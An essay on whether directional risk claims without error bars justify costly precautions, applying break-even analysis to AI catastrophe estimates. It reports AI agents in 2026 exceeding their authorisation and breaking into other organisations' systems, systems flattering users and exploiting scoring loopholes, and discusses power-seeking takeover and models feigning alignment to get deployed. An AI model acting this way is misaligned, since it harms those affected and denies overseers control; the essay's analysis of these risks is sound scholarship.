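# Whether directional risk claims without error bars can justify costly precaution

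## What a directional risk claim says, and how to price acting on it

A directional risk claim is a statement that an action makes a harm more or less likely, without an estimate of how much. Doctors, engineers and regulators constantly make such claims, often because their evidence establishes only the direction. Many warnings about AI catastrophe take this form, as did parts of the early case against ozone-depleting chemicals.

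A costly precaution is a protective measure, such as shutting down an industry, that is expensive enough to be a mistake if the risk were negligible. Opponents of such measures tend to ask for error bars, meaning a stated range that the speaker believes contains the probability or size of the harm. Supporters tend to answer that the harm may occur before error bars are available. Which side has the stronger argument depends on how much information a directional claim contains and how much the decision requires.

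### From a direction to a distribution

Suppose a homeowner is thinking of paving her garden. A neighbour points out that less rain soaks away through paving, so her cellar will be more likely to flood. This is a directional claim. She learns something from it, since she might have thought paving made no difference. But the claim is true whether paving raises the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 10.01% or from 10% to 40%.

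A ranking puts two risks in order. For example, the cellar is more likely to flood than the kitchen above it. This has no numbers either, so she could accept it whether she thought both chances were tiny or both were large. If the previous owner tells her that the cellar floods at least one year in twenty, she has a lower bound of 5% a year. A range, such as 5% to 15%, adds an upper bound. A full probability distribution gives a probability for every outcome she might care about. An insurer's table, for example, might list the chances of a dry year, of ten centimetres of water, of half a metre and so on, with the probabilities adding up to one.

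The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a similar ladder. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) starts with quantities that might change in either direction, then moves to those whose sign can be identified but whose size cannot. The later steps are an order of magnitude (which an earlier IPCC note defines as the sign and the size to within a factor of ten), a range, a probability and a full distribution. Authors who can report only a sign must explain how far they can rule out the opposite change. This is important because a directional claim is worth little if the opposite effect is about as plausible.

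Mastrandrea and colleagues also distinguish confidence from probability. Scientists can have very high confidence that an activity raises a risk and still have no idea by how much. A claim that a practice makes things worse is therefore still directional, even if the person making it is certain. By contrast, their term "likely" sets a lower bound on probability. It covers 66% to 100%, and "very likely" covers 90% to 100%.

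If one thing ranks above another and the lower-ranked one has a known value, that value is a lower bound for the higher-ranked one. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who earlier headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives a business example in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). A property company does not know what its flats will rent for, but it knows that less desirable flats nearby rent for $900 a month and that its investment is profitable at any rent over $800. The company can go ahead without a forecast because its own flats should rent for at least $900.

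### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Which of these claims a person can honestly make depends on the kind of ignorance they face. The standard terms come from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Knight wanted to explain business profit. He argued that a firm that knows the probability of every outcome need not foresee how any single venture will turn out, because losses average out over many ventures and the firm can treat them as a fixed cost. Profit and loss in his sense come from uncertainty that no firm can treat this way. This reasoning is hard to apply to a disaster that can happen only once, because there is no series of ventures to average over.

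John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in a passage that Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, dates to 1937. Keynes treated roulette and life expectancy as measurable, but wrote of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, refines the scheme, and his terms are the ones to keep:

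- Risk: people can list the possible outcomes and put a probability on each.
- Knightian uncertainty: they can list the outcomes but can assign no probabilities to them.
- Bounded uncertainty: they know that a probability lies between two limits, say 10% and 20%, and know nothing more about it.
- Ignorance: they cannot specify the probabilities or even the nature of the harms.

Bounded uncertainty can be close to plain risk, as with probability limits of 1.99% and 2%, or close to what Sunstein calls "pure" Knightian uncertainty, as with limits of 1% and 99%.

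A directional claim can hold even when the odds are entirely unknown. One of Sunstein's illustrations is an urn of 250 balls, blue and green in unknown proportion, from which a player draws one, winning $1,000 on blue and paying $1,000 on green. If someone then adds ten green balls, a step not in his essay, the player knows that her chances have got worse (unless every ball was already green), even though she never knew what they were. She can infer this from the mechanism, without any record of past draws. Many real directional claims are also based on a mechanism rather than a record of outcomes.

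Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Phillips-Robins applies this idea to government, arguing that an official can turn down a bet but cannot avoid choosing a climate policy, because doing nothing is also a choice, and any choice amounts to a bet on the costs and benefits. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this does not show that the dogs never face uncertainty.

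These positions conflict less than they seem to. As Phillips-Robins maintains, a choice reveals the number a person acted on, but it does not justify that number, which was Knight's concern. Knowing the wager is still useful, and it is simple to compute.

### The break-even test

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the disaster happens, and p the probability of the disaster without the precaution. Let e be the share of that probability that the precaution removes, so that e = 1 means complete protection and e = 0 means none.

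Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, the probability falls to p × (1 − e), so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but the decision-maker has also paid C. Acting is better on expected value when

p × L > p × (1 − e) × L + C,

which simplifies to

p × e × L > C.

Dividing through gives the break-even probability, the value of p at which the precaution's expected benefit exactly equals its cost:

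p = C / (e × L).

If a $50 billion precaution would cut the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by a quarter, then e × L is $2.5 trillion. Dividing $50 billion by $2.5 trillion gives 0.02, so the precaution is worth buying if and only if the disaster has more than a 2% chance of happening.

The break-even probability depends heavily on e. If the measure removes only 5% of the probability of disaster, the break-even figure rises to 10%. If it removes less than 0.5%, the measure isn't worth its cost even when the disaster is otherwise certain. People who argue about catastrophic risks focus mostly on p, but doubts about e can weaken the case for a precaution just as much.

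The formula treats C as certain, assumes that the precaution creates no dangers of its own, and counts a loss of $10 trillion as exactly ten thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Someone who thinks very large losses are disproportionately bad can use a larger L, which lowers the break-even point. Even with corrections for all three, the left-hand side still needs a figure.

American regulators have long used a version of this test. Sunstein's 2014 article quotes Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for regulatory analysis, under which agencies should ask how small unquantifiable benefits could be before a rule's net benefits fall to zero. He sees the same habit in ordinary life, when someone who knows the price of a holiday but has only a vague idea of how much they would enjoy it asks how good it would have to be to be worth the price.

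A directional claim means only that p × e, the amount by which the precaution cuts the probability of disaster, is above zero. For the precaution to be worth its cost in the worked example, p × e has to be above C / L, which is half a percentage point. The directional claim is consistent with a cut of a millionth of a percentage point, which would waste nearly all of society's $50 billion, and with a cut of ten points, which would bring a benefit worth $1 trillion.

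A directional claim can justify a precaution that costs nothing, because any reduction in risk is worth more than zero. Sunstein grants that someone asked for $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe of unknown probability might as well pay. Strictly, though, a direction alone doesn't justify even that. Spending $1 to avoid a $10 trillion disaster is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than one part in ten trillion. Nearly everyone will assume that it does, which means they are assuming a lower bound on the reduction. This bound is so low that nobody asks for evidence, so it is easy to overlook that a $50 billion precaution also depends on a lower bound.

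The urn example gives the same result on a smaller scale. The ten extra green balls raise the chance of losing by between zero and 3.85 percentage points, with the maximum if the urn held no green balls to begin with. Since drawing a green ball instead of a blue one costs the player $2,000, keeping the extra balls out has an expected value to her of at most about $77. If the organiser asks $100 to leave them out, she should refuse. If he asks $20, knowing only that the extra balls raise her risk isn't enough for her to decide.

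Directional claims are even harder to act on when they favor opposite choices. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski describes a doctor choosing between watching a patient at risk of illness and treating the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment does more to prevent the illness, but it also has side effects that watching may avoid. Both claims may be beyond dispute, but the doctor can't decide from them alone, because the choice depends on the relative size of the two effects. Manski concludes that qualitative discussion cannot settle trade-offs rigorously. A costly precaution always involves a trade-off of this kind, if only against other uses of the money.

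### How much of a number is enough

A decision-maker still doesn't need full error bars, let alone a probability distribution. In the worked example, suppose good evidence puts the probability of disaster at 3% or more and the figure of a quarter for e is sound. The precaution is then worth buying at this price whether the true probability is 3% or 60%. The difference matters for many other purposes, but knowing the upper end of the range could not change this decision. Similarly, solid evidence that the probability is below 1% would be enough to reject the precaution.

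However, the bound has to apply to p × e, the chance of disaster multiplied by the share of that chance the precaution removes. If a warning puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more and the precaution removes a quarter of it, the product is at least 2.5%, which is above a 2% threshold. If nobody knows how much the precaution removes, the warning gives a lower bound on p but only a direction for p × e.

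Manski observes that research based on weak but credible assumptions generally yields bounds on a quantity, while an exact prediction usually requires assumptions that are harder to defend. A lower bound is therefore much less to ask for than a forecast, and researchers can sometimes provide one when a forecast would be guesswork.

Sunstein gives two cases in which bounds on the benefits are enough to decide, without any probabilities. In the first, a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, but analysts cannot say how likely any point in that range is. The regulation should still go forward, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the second, a new technology imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, again with no probabilities attached. Banning it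 would be a bad idea for the same reason. The same test can support a regulation or count against one, depending on where the bounds fall, so uncertainty about size does not always favour caution.

Both bounds on the benefits have to fall on the same side of the cost. If the benefits of the $100 million regulation ran from $50 million to $5 billion, the uncertainty would still be bounded, but the test would not show whether the regulation was justified. Sunstein's 2014 article includes a similar case, a $100 million rule whose low-end benefits lie between $80 million and $300 million. The agency then needs at least a rough expected value for that low end before it can decide.

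A low break-even figure can easily be mistaken for evidence that a precaution will work. When the US Department of Justice wrote standards to reduce rape in prisons, it put a money value on preventing a case but did not estimate how many cases the standards would prevent. Instead, it calculated that the standards would pay for themselves if they prevented 1,671 of roughly 260,000 cases a year, about two-thirds of one per cent. Sunstein broadly approves of the analysis but faults the department for not explaining why 1,671 was a reasonable lower bound on the number of cases prevented. The calculation showed how many cases the standards had to prevent, but the claim that they would prevent that many, though plausible in this instance, needed its own support.

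Sunstein concludes that break-even analysis cannot solve problems with no bounds at all. He imagines one technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of possible, exceptionally serious harms to which nobody can assign a probability, and another whose costs and benefits might each be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more.

In his 2014 article, Sunstein is blunter about what officials are doing if they proceed anyway. Suppose a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a rule to make one less likely costs $5 billion. The rule breaks even if it has one chance in 200 of averting a crisis, so an agency that can show at least that chance can justify the cost. Suppose another rule costs $500 million and reduces the risk by an amount nobody can specify. An agency that adopts it on the ground that the benefits justify the costs is, in his words, "opting for precaution, relying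 on a hunch, or stating the conclusion". He applies the same judgment to protection against terrorist attacks.

Critics might say that an agency in this position could just as well flip a coin, and Sunstein concedes that the objection has considerable force. He replies that stating the break-even figure at least records what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile, so that others can judge whether it is plausible and revisit it as evidence comes in. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the practice provided it does not divert effort from measuring the benefits themselves. That condition is fair, because an official who can always rely on a low threshold has less reason to find out whether the rule meets it.

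### The argument and its disputed premise

People who hold that a direction alone can justify a costly precaution are relying, openly or not, on an argument with three premises.

1. Direction: the activity makes the disaster more likely, and the precaution makes it less likely.
2. Stakes: the disaster would be enormous compared with the cost of the precaution.
3. Decision rule: when an activity makes an enormous disaster more likely and nobody can say how likely, those who could take the precaution ought to pay for it.

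From these it follows that there is a duty to pay.

Critics can and often do dispute the direction or the stakes in a particular case, but the general dispute is over the decision rule, because expected value does not support the argument. Larger stakes lower the break-even probability (a disaster a hundred times as costly brings the 2% in the worked example down to 0.02%), but finite stakes never bring it to zero, and a directional claim guarantees only a number above zero. A defender of the argument can add a lower bound on how far the precaution cuts the probability, but the claim is then no longer merely directional, and the bound needs evidence. Or the defender can replace expected value with a rule that works without probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall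 from the best choice in hindsight. The defender must then explain why not knowing the odds should count in favour of paying, and why the duty should be to pay $50 billion rather than $5 billion or $500 billion.

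## AI catastrophe arguments and the charge of false precision

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, because none has happened. People who expect one argue from the way companies build AI systems and from what much more capable systems might do. Many of them give a probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), and some ask governments for very costly precautions based on it. Critics call these numbers false precision, meaning that they look better supported than they are.

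### What the premises establish

The usual argument has three premises: that companies will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals, that training does not reliably determine those goals, and that many of the goals a system might acquire conflict with human survival. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes these systems more exactly. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and can work out how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

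The claim that companies will build such systems comes closest to having a probability that evidence can support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, points out that goal-directed behaviour is economically useful and that the leading companies are explicitly trying to produce it. Forecasters can also predict when AI will pass particular tests and later check whether they were right. With a clear definition of "very capable", the evidence may support a lower bound on the chance that companies will build very capable systems by a given date.

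The claim about training implies that unintended goals are more likely than they would be if developers could write goals in directly, but it gives no estimate of how often they arise. Developers train a system by adjusting the numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well on some measure. As Carlsmith notes, they do not directly control or understand the objectives that result. A system that behaves well in training may have the goal its developers wanted, or a different goal that produces the same behaviour there.

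Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think sufficiently intelligent systems will almost always develop preferences that their training did not aim for. They compare training with evolution, which favoured humans who left descendants and produced humans who like ice cream, a result that would have been hard to predict. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they published on their AI company's website, so they have an interest in the answer. They argue that natural selection acts only on the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas the standard training method adjusts every parameter of the network. Barnett and his co-authors think a human upbringing is a better model, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest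 will very probably condemn it too.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, training fixes goals better than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But Barnett and colleagues also accept that existing systems flatter users and exploit loopholes in how developers score them. Both sides therefore agree that training can go wrong, but disagree about how far and how often.

The last premise, that many goals conflict with human survival, also supports a directional claim. Power is useful for nearly any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire power and to stop people from interfering. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) makes the stronger claim that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. It warns against inferring from "we don't know the specifics" that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones.

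That warning is sound, but it also applies in the other direction. "Most possible goals" describes a share of possibilities, which is a probability only if training picks among them more or less at random. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. One could say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, yet nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. The example makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because people have long experience of co-workers and none of superintelligence.

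*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to test, and several of them begin with "some": some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, and some of those systems will seek power. A single clear case can establish such a claim, but establishing how often misalignment or power-seeking occurs takes far more evidence.

Even if all three premises are true, a system with hostile goals might fail to overthrow humanity. A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions it leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A lower bound on the probability of catastrophe requires a lower bound on every step, because the whole chain fails if any step does. An upper bound is easier to find, since the chain can't be more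 probable than its least probable step.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith turned the argument into a percentage by splitting it into six steps. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- 65% that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems of the kind he describes;
- 80% that there will be strong incentives to build them;
- 40% that systems which would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which would, but which still look attractive to deploy;
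- 65% that some deployed systems will then seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage;
- 40% that this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
- 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%.

None of the inputs is a measurement, so it matters how much the result changes when they do. A pessimist who accepts Carlsmith's structure but raises the probability of each step by ten percentage points (the last can rise only to 100%) gets a product of 12.7%. An optimist who lowers each step by ten points gets 1.6%. These results differ by a factor of nearly eight, though the disagreements behind them would be hard to notice in conversation. In the earlier worked example, a $50 billion precaution broke even at a 2% chance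 of disaster, so the pessimist would pay for it and the optimist would not.

Carlsmith ran similar tests and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also calls the product a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. But the product is a lower bound only for someone who accepts his six numbers.

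Averaging creates a further problem. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if AI of this kind is invented. But the essay models the uncertainty in each step and treats means as misleading, so its "best estimate" is about 1.6%.

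The average risk can be much higher than the risk people probably face. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their average is 25%, but the true risk is probably 9% or less, since three of the four products are. The break-even test should use the average, because even a small chance of living in a very dangerous world adds to the expected loss. The essay therefore gives less reason to refuse a precaution than its headline figure suggests.

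### Near-certainty and a few per cent

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond soon with aggressive policy. For six steps like Carlsmith's to yield a 90% chance, each step would need an average probability of about 98%.

Yudkowsky calls this way of calculating the probability the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith takes the worry seriously. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had already come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, in which case adding steps lowers the result whatever the facts. Carlsmith replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

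Yudkowsky and Soares reach near-certainty by a different argument. They hold that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however developers train it, and that developers will have only one try. Mistakes are survivable only until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, so methods that engineers could test only on weaker systems must work the first time on stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this threshold is so sharp. They say that Microsoft is hard to switch off but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which developers can find and fix problems. Their broader objection is that a theory can't justify near-certainty about future AI systems if it makes no testable predictions about current ones.

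Other critics accept the direction and much of the reasoning but put the risk at a few per cent. One reviewer of the book gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents. He gives a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, a 70% chance that better methods succeed if it doesn't, a 60% chance that a near miss prompts a shutdown if those fail too, and a 20% chance that the AI couldn't disempower everyone anyway. Together, these estimates leave a 2.6% risk, which he regards as dire.

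The reviewer's figure and MIRI's differ by a factor of about 35. Both figures are above 2%, so the reviewer and MIRI could still agree to buy the $50 billion precaution in the worked example if they thought it would work. They would be much less likely to agree on a worldwide ban, which costs far more.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. They start from the principle that a legitimate state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Officials who rely on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from. This is especially important when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, as with a ban on releasing AI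 models openly. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as an aid to private companies.

They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and different choices might change the insurer's estimate by 20% or so. The choice takes more judgment for political events. No country had left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit to past failed negotiations or to past withdrawals from treaties.

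People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction through AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory, as researchers do for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI would need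 by assuming that it matches the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much weaker than the asteroid physics. Such estimates also don't address whether people could control the AI.

That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on this is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in fields such as geopolitics, estimated the risk of extinction and tried to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, the 75th percentile was only 1%, and the 25th was indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' chart.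 Few participants changed their minds, although they had a financial incentive to persuade others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether past success is a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate of AI catastrophe. They argue that skill at predicting elections needn't carry over to AI catastrophe, and that ordinary scoring would not expose someone who exaggerates rare risks.

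They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. How many predictions would it take for F to come out ahead with 95% confidence?

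The lowest probability G will state is ε, here 0.01. The forecasters' methods differ only for events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of all events. F's expected advantage on those events is on the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is on the order of ε² and ε³. Luck makes the average score over N events vary by about √(0.1/N), so detecting F's advantage requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ predictions (a hundred million) under the log score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

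These figures depend on F and G predicting different events, so that most of the luck comes from ordinary events on which the two would have agreed. If they predict the same events, their scores on the ordinary ones cancel, and a similar calculation (not in the essay) gives about 100,000 predictions under either rule. Looking only at rare events takes even fewer predictions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen.

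So exaggeration is detectable in a field with hundreds of comparable rare events. The main obstacle to detecting it in claims about AI catastrophe is, again, the lack of such a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting it. Carlsmith concedes that he may have a similar bias, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually concerned about it. The log score also discourages very low estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimation as well, but set them aside because they think those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.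 That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for the wider fault of stating exact predictions or firm conclusions when the assumptions behind them are too weak to make them credible. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is open to this charge, as would be an official's flat assurance that the risk is 0.38%. Carlsmith mostly avoids it, since he calls his 5% estimate highly unstable and publishes a range of 1% to 40%, but others commit it when they quote the 5% without the range.

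### Newer estimates

AI has advanced a great deal since the tournament, but estimates of its risk still differ widely. Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still takes its human comparison from a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

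In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo what people have written, including the published surveys. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Agreement among systems that share so much training text is weak evidence of the size of the risk, so the narrow range should not be read as error bars.

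Survey results depend heavily on who answers, and also on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who had chosen to attend and who answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys on AI give substantially different results when the organisers frame the question differently.

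Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Sergiu Klainerman, 2026) collects several from current and former staff of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

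*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what an estimate must specify to have a definite meaning: the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions. It also distinguishes a catastrophe from an existential outcome, since humanity might recover from a catastrophe or might gradually lose control of its future without one. Few of the figures in circulation meet these requirements, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

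Advocates of costly measures still cite such figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its proposal partly with a 20% estimate from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bengio's estimate was for AI turning out catastrophic and Amodei's was for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, either of which could happen without human extinction.

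A government deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs to know how far the precaution would cut the risk, and almost none of these numbers measure that. Williams comes close, because he says what his 70% assumes. If he also gave a figure for a world with regulation, the difference would be his estimate of how far regulation cuts the risk. The 2023 question covers only the overall risk, so even perfect answers would not establish the value of any particular measure.

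### Replies to the charge

Phillips-Robins's point about climate policy also applies to AI. A government that turns down the $50 billion precaution is betting that the chance of disaster is below 2%, unless it has some other reason to refuse. Carlsmith likewise says that people's actions "express 'bets'" about the future even if they make no forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this reply because they write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic policy implications, possibly including a halt to AI development. An official who agrees and still rejects drastic measures must either put the risk well below 1% or believe the measures would not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is the legitimacy argument, that a government may decline to coerce people when it can't justify its estimate to them, whatever its officials privately believe. That answer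 is strongest against restrictions on freedom and weaker against public spending on research, which governments routinely fund on disputed grounds.

Carlsmith also defends numbers as a way to communicate. "Significant risk" could mean 1% or 50%, and a percentage at least lets people find out that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works in practice. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They comment that 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, an objection that is easy to understand only because Khan gave a number.

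A range avoids implying that anyone knows the exact figure, but Carlsmith's 1% to 40% would not settle whether the $50 billion precaution is worthwhile, because the break-even point of 2% lies inside it. The ends of a range also need as much support as a point estimate. Carlsmith got his 1% by entering low guesses for each step, and the tournament's 0.25% to 12% describes the spread of expert opinion, so the true probability could lie outside both ranges.

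Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice raises the same difficulty. They tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development because "not only are such policies unnecessary, they are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This is a directional claim, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. If there is no reference class or theory for AI catastrophe, it is hard to see on what basis anyone could say how restrictions would affect its probability. By their own standard, officials should give this claim no more weight than an unsupported p(doom). The rest of their case doesn't depend on the claim, including their preference for policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

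### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, AI companies reported several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted beyond what their developers had authorised, in some cases getting into other organisations' computer systems. These were real events, so they are a different kind of evidence from an analogy with evolution or a survey of opinion.

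These incidents bear most directly on the premise about training, since they show that developers' methods did not keep capable agents within set limits. They also weaken the complaint that no observations support the argument for catastrophe. They are less informative about whether AI systems acquire goals that conflict with human survival, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task is dangerous but may have no aim beyond that task.

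To test whether the incidents bound the probability of catastrophe, suppose they persuaded someone to accept Carlsmith's first three steps outright, which is generous because his definition requires systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. With his other numbers unchanged, the product rises from 5% to about 25%. But a sceptic could accept the same three steps and put the chance of trillion-dollar damage growing into the disempowerment of humanity at 1% instead of 40%, which gives a product of about 0.6%. The incidents don't show which estimate is right, because none has come near that stage.

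Treating the incidents as ordinary statistical evidence leads to the same conclusion. Suppose, as a guess, that they were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should then move to about 1.1%, and someone who started with the AI experts' 3% should move to about 8.5%. Both now think the risk is higher, but the second estimate is still more than seven times the first.

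It may even be too high. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", failures in weaker systems, before any truly destructive failure. He counted them as a reason for hope because they could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Barnett and colleagues also expect a period in which developers see problems and correct them. If both sides predicted such incidents, their occurrence is at most weak evidence for either side.

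Agents' behavior after the corrections is more informative. Developers can run the same controlled tests on successive systems and measure how often agents exceed their authority. If an agent did so in none of 3,000 independent trials, developers could say with 95% confidence that the rate under those conditions was below about 0.1%. This would bound one part of the problem, but the bound would hold outside the tests only if the agent behaved the same way there. Carlsmith's argument includes the possibility that a system will pretend to be better aligned than it is to get deployed.

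## The maximin rule and the precautionary principle

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. Sunstein quotes an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, one should choose B because a slap is better than being shot. A might be better if the chooser knew that it almost always pays $100 and that B almost always leads to the slap, but the example assumes that she doesn't know the odds.

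The maximin rule seems well suited to directional claims, because someone who warns of a disaster without error bars lacks a number required for the break-even test but not for maximin. The main alternative is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which economists call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since having no information about the chances is no reason to believe they are equal.

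However, a person who ignores probabilities also ignores changes in probability, which are all that a directional claim reports. Ignoring probabilities can even count against taking precautions, as in an example by Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at -12 and the harm to the animals at -5. The worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and sick animals (-17), while the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake (-12). Maximin therefore favors leaving the lake alone, which Hansson regards as the precautionary choice.

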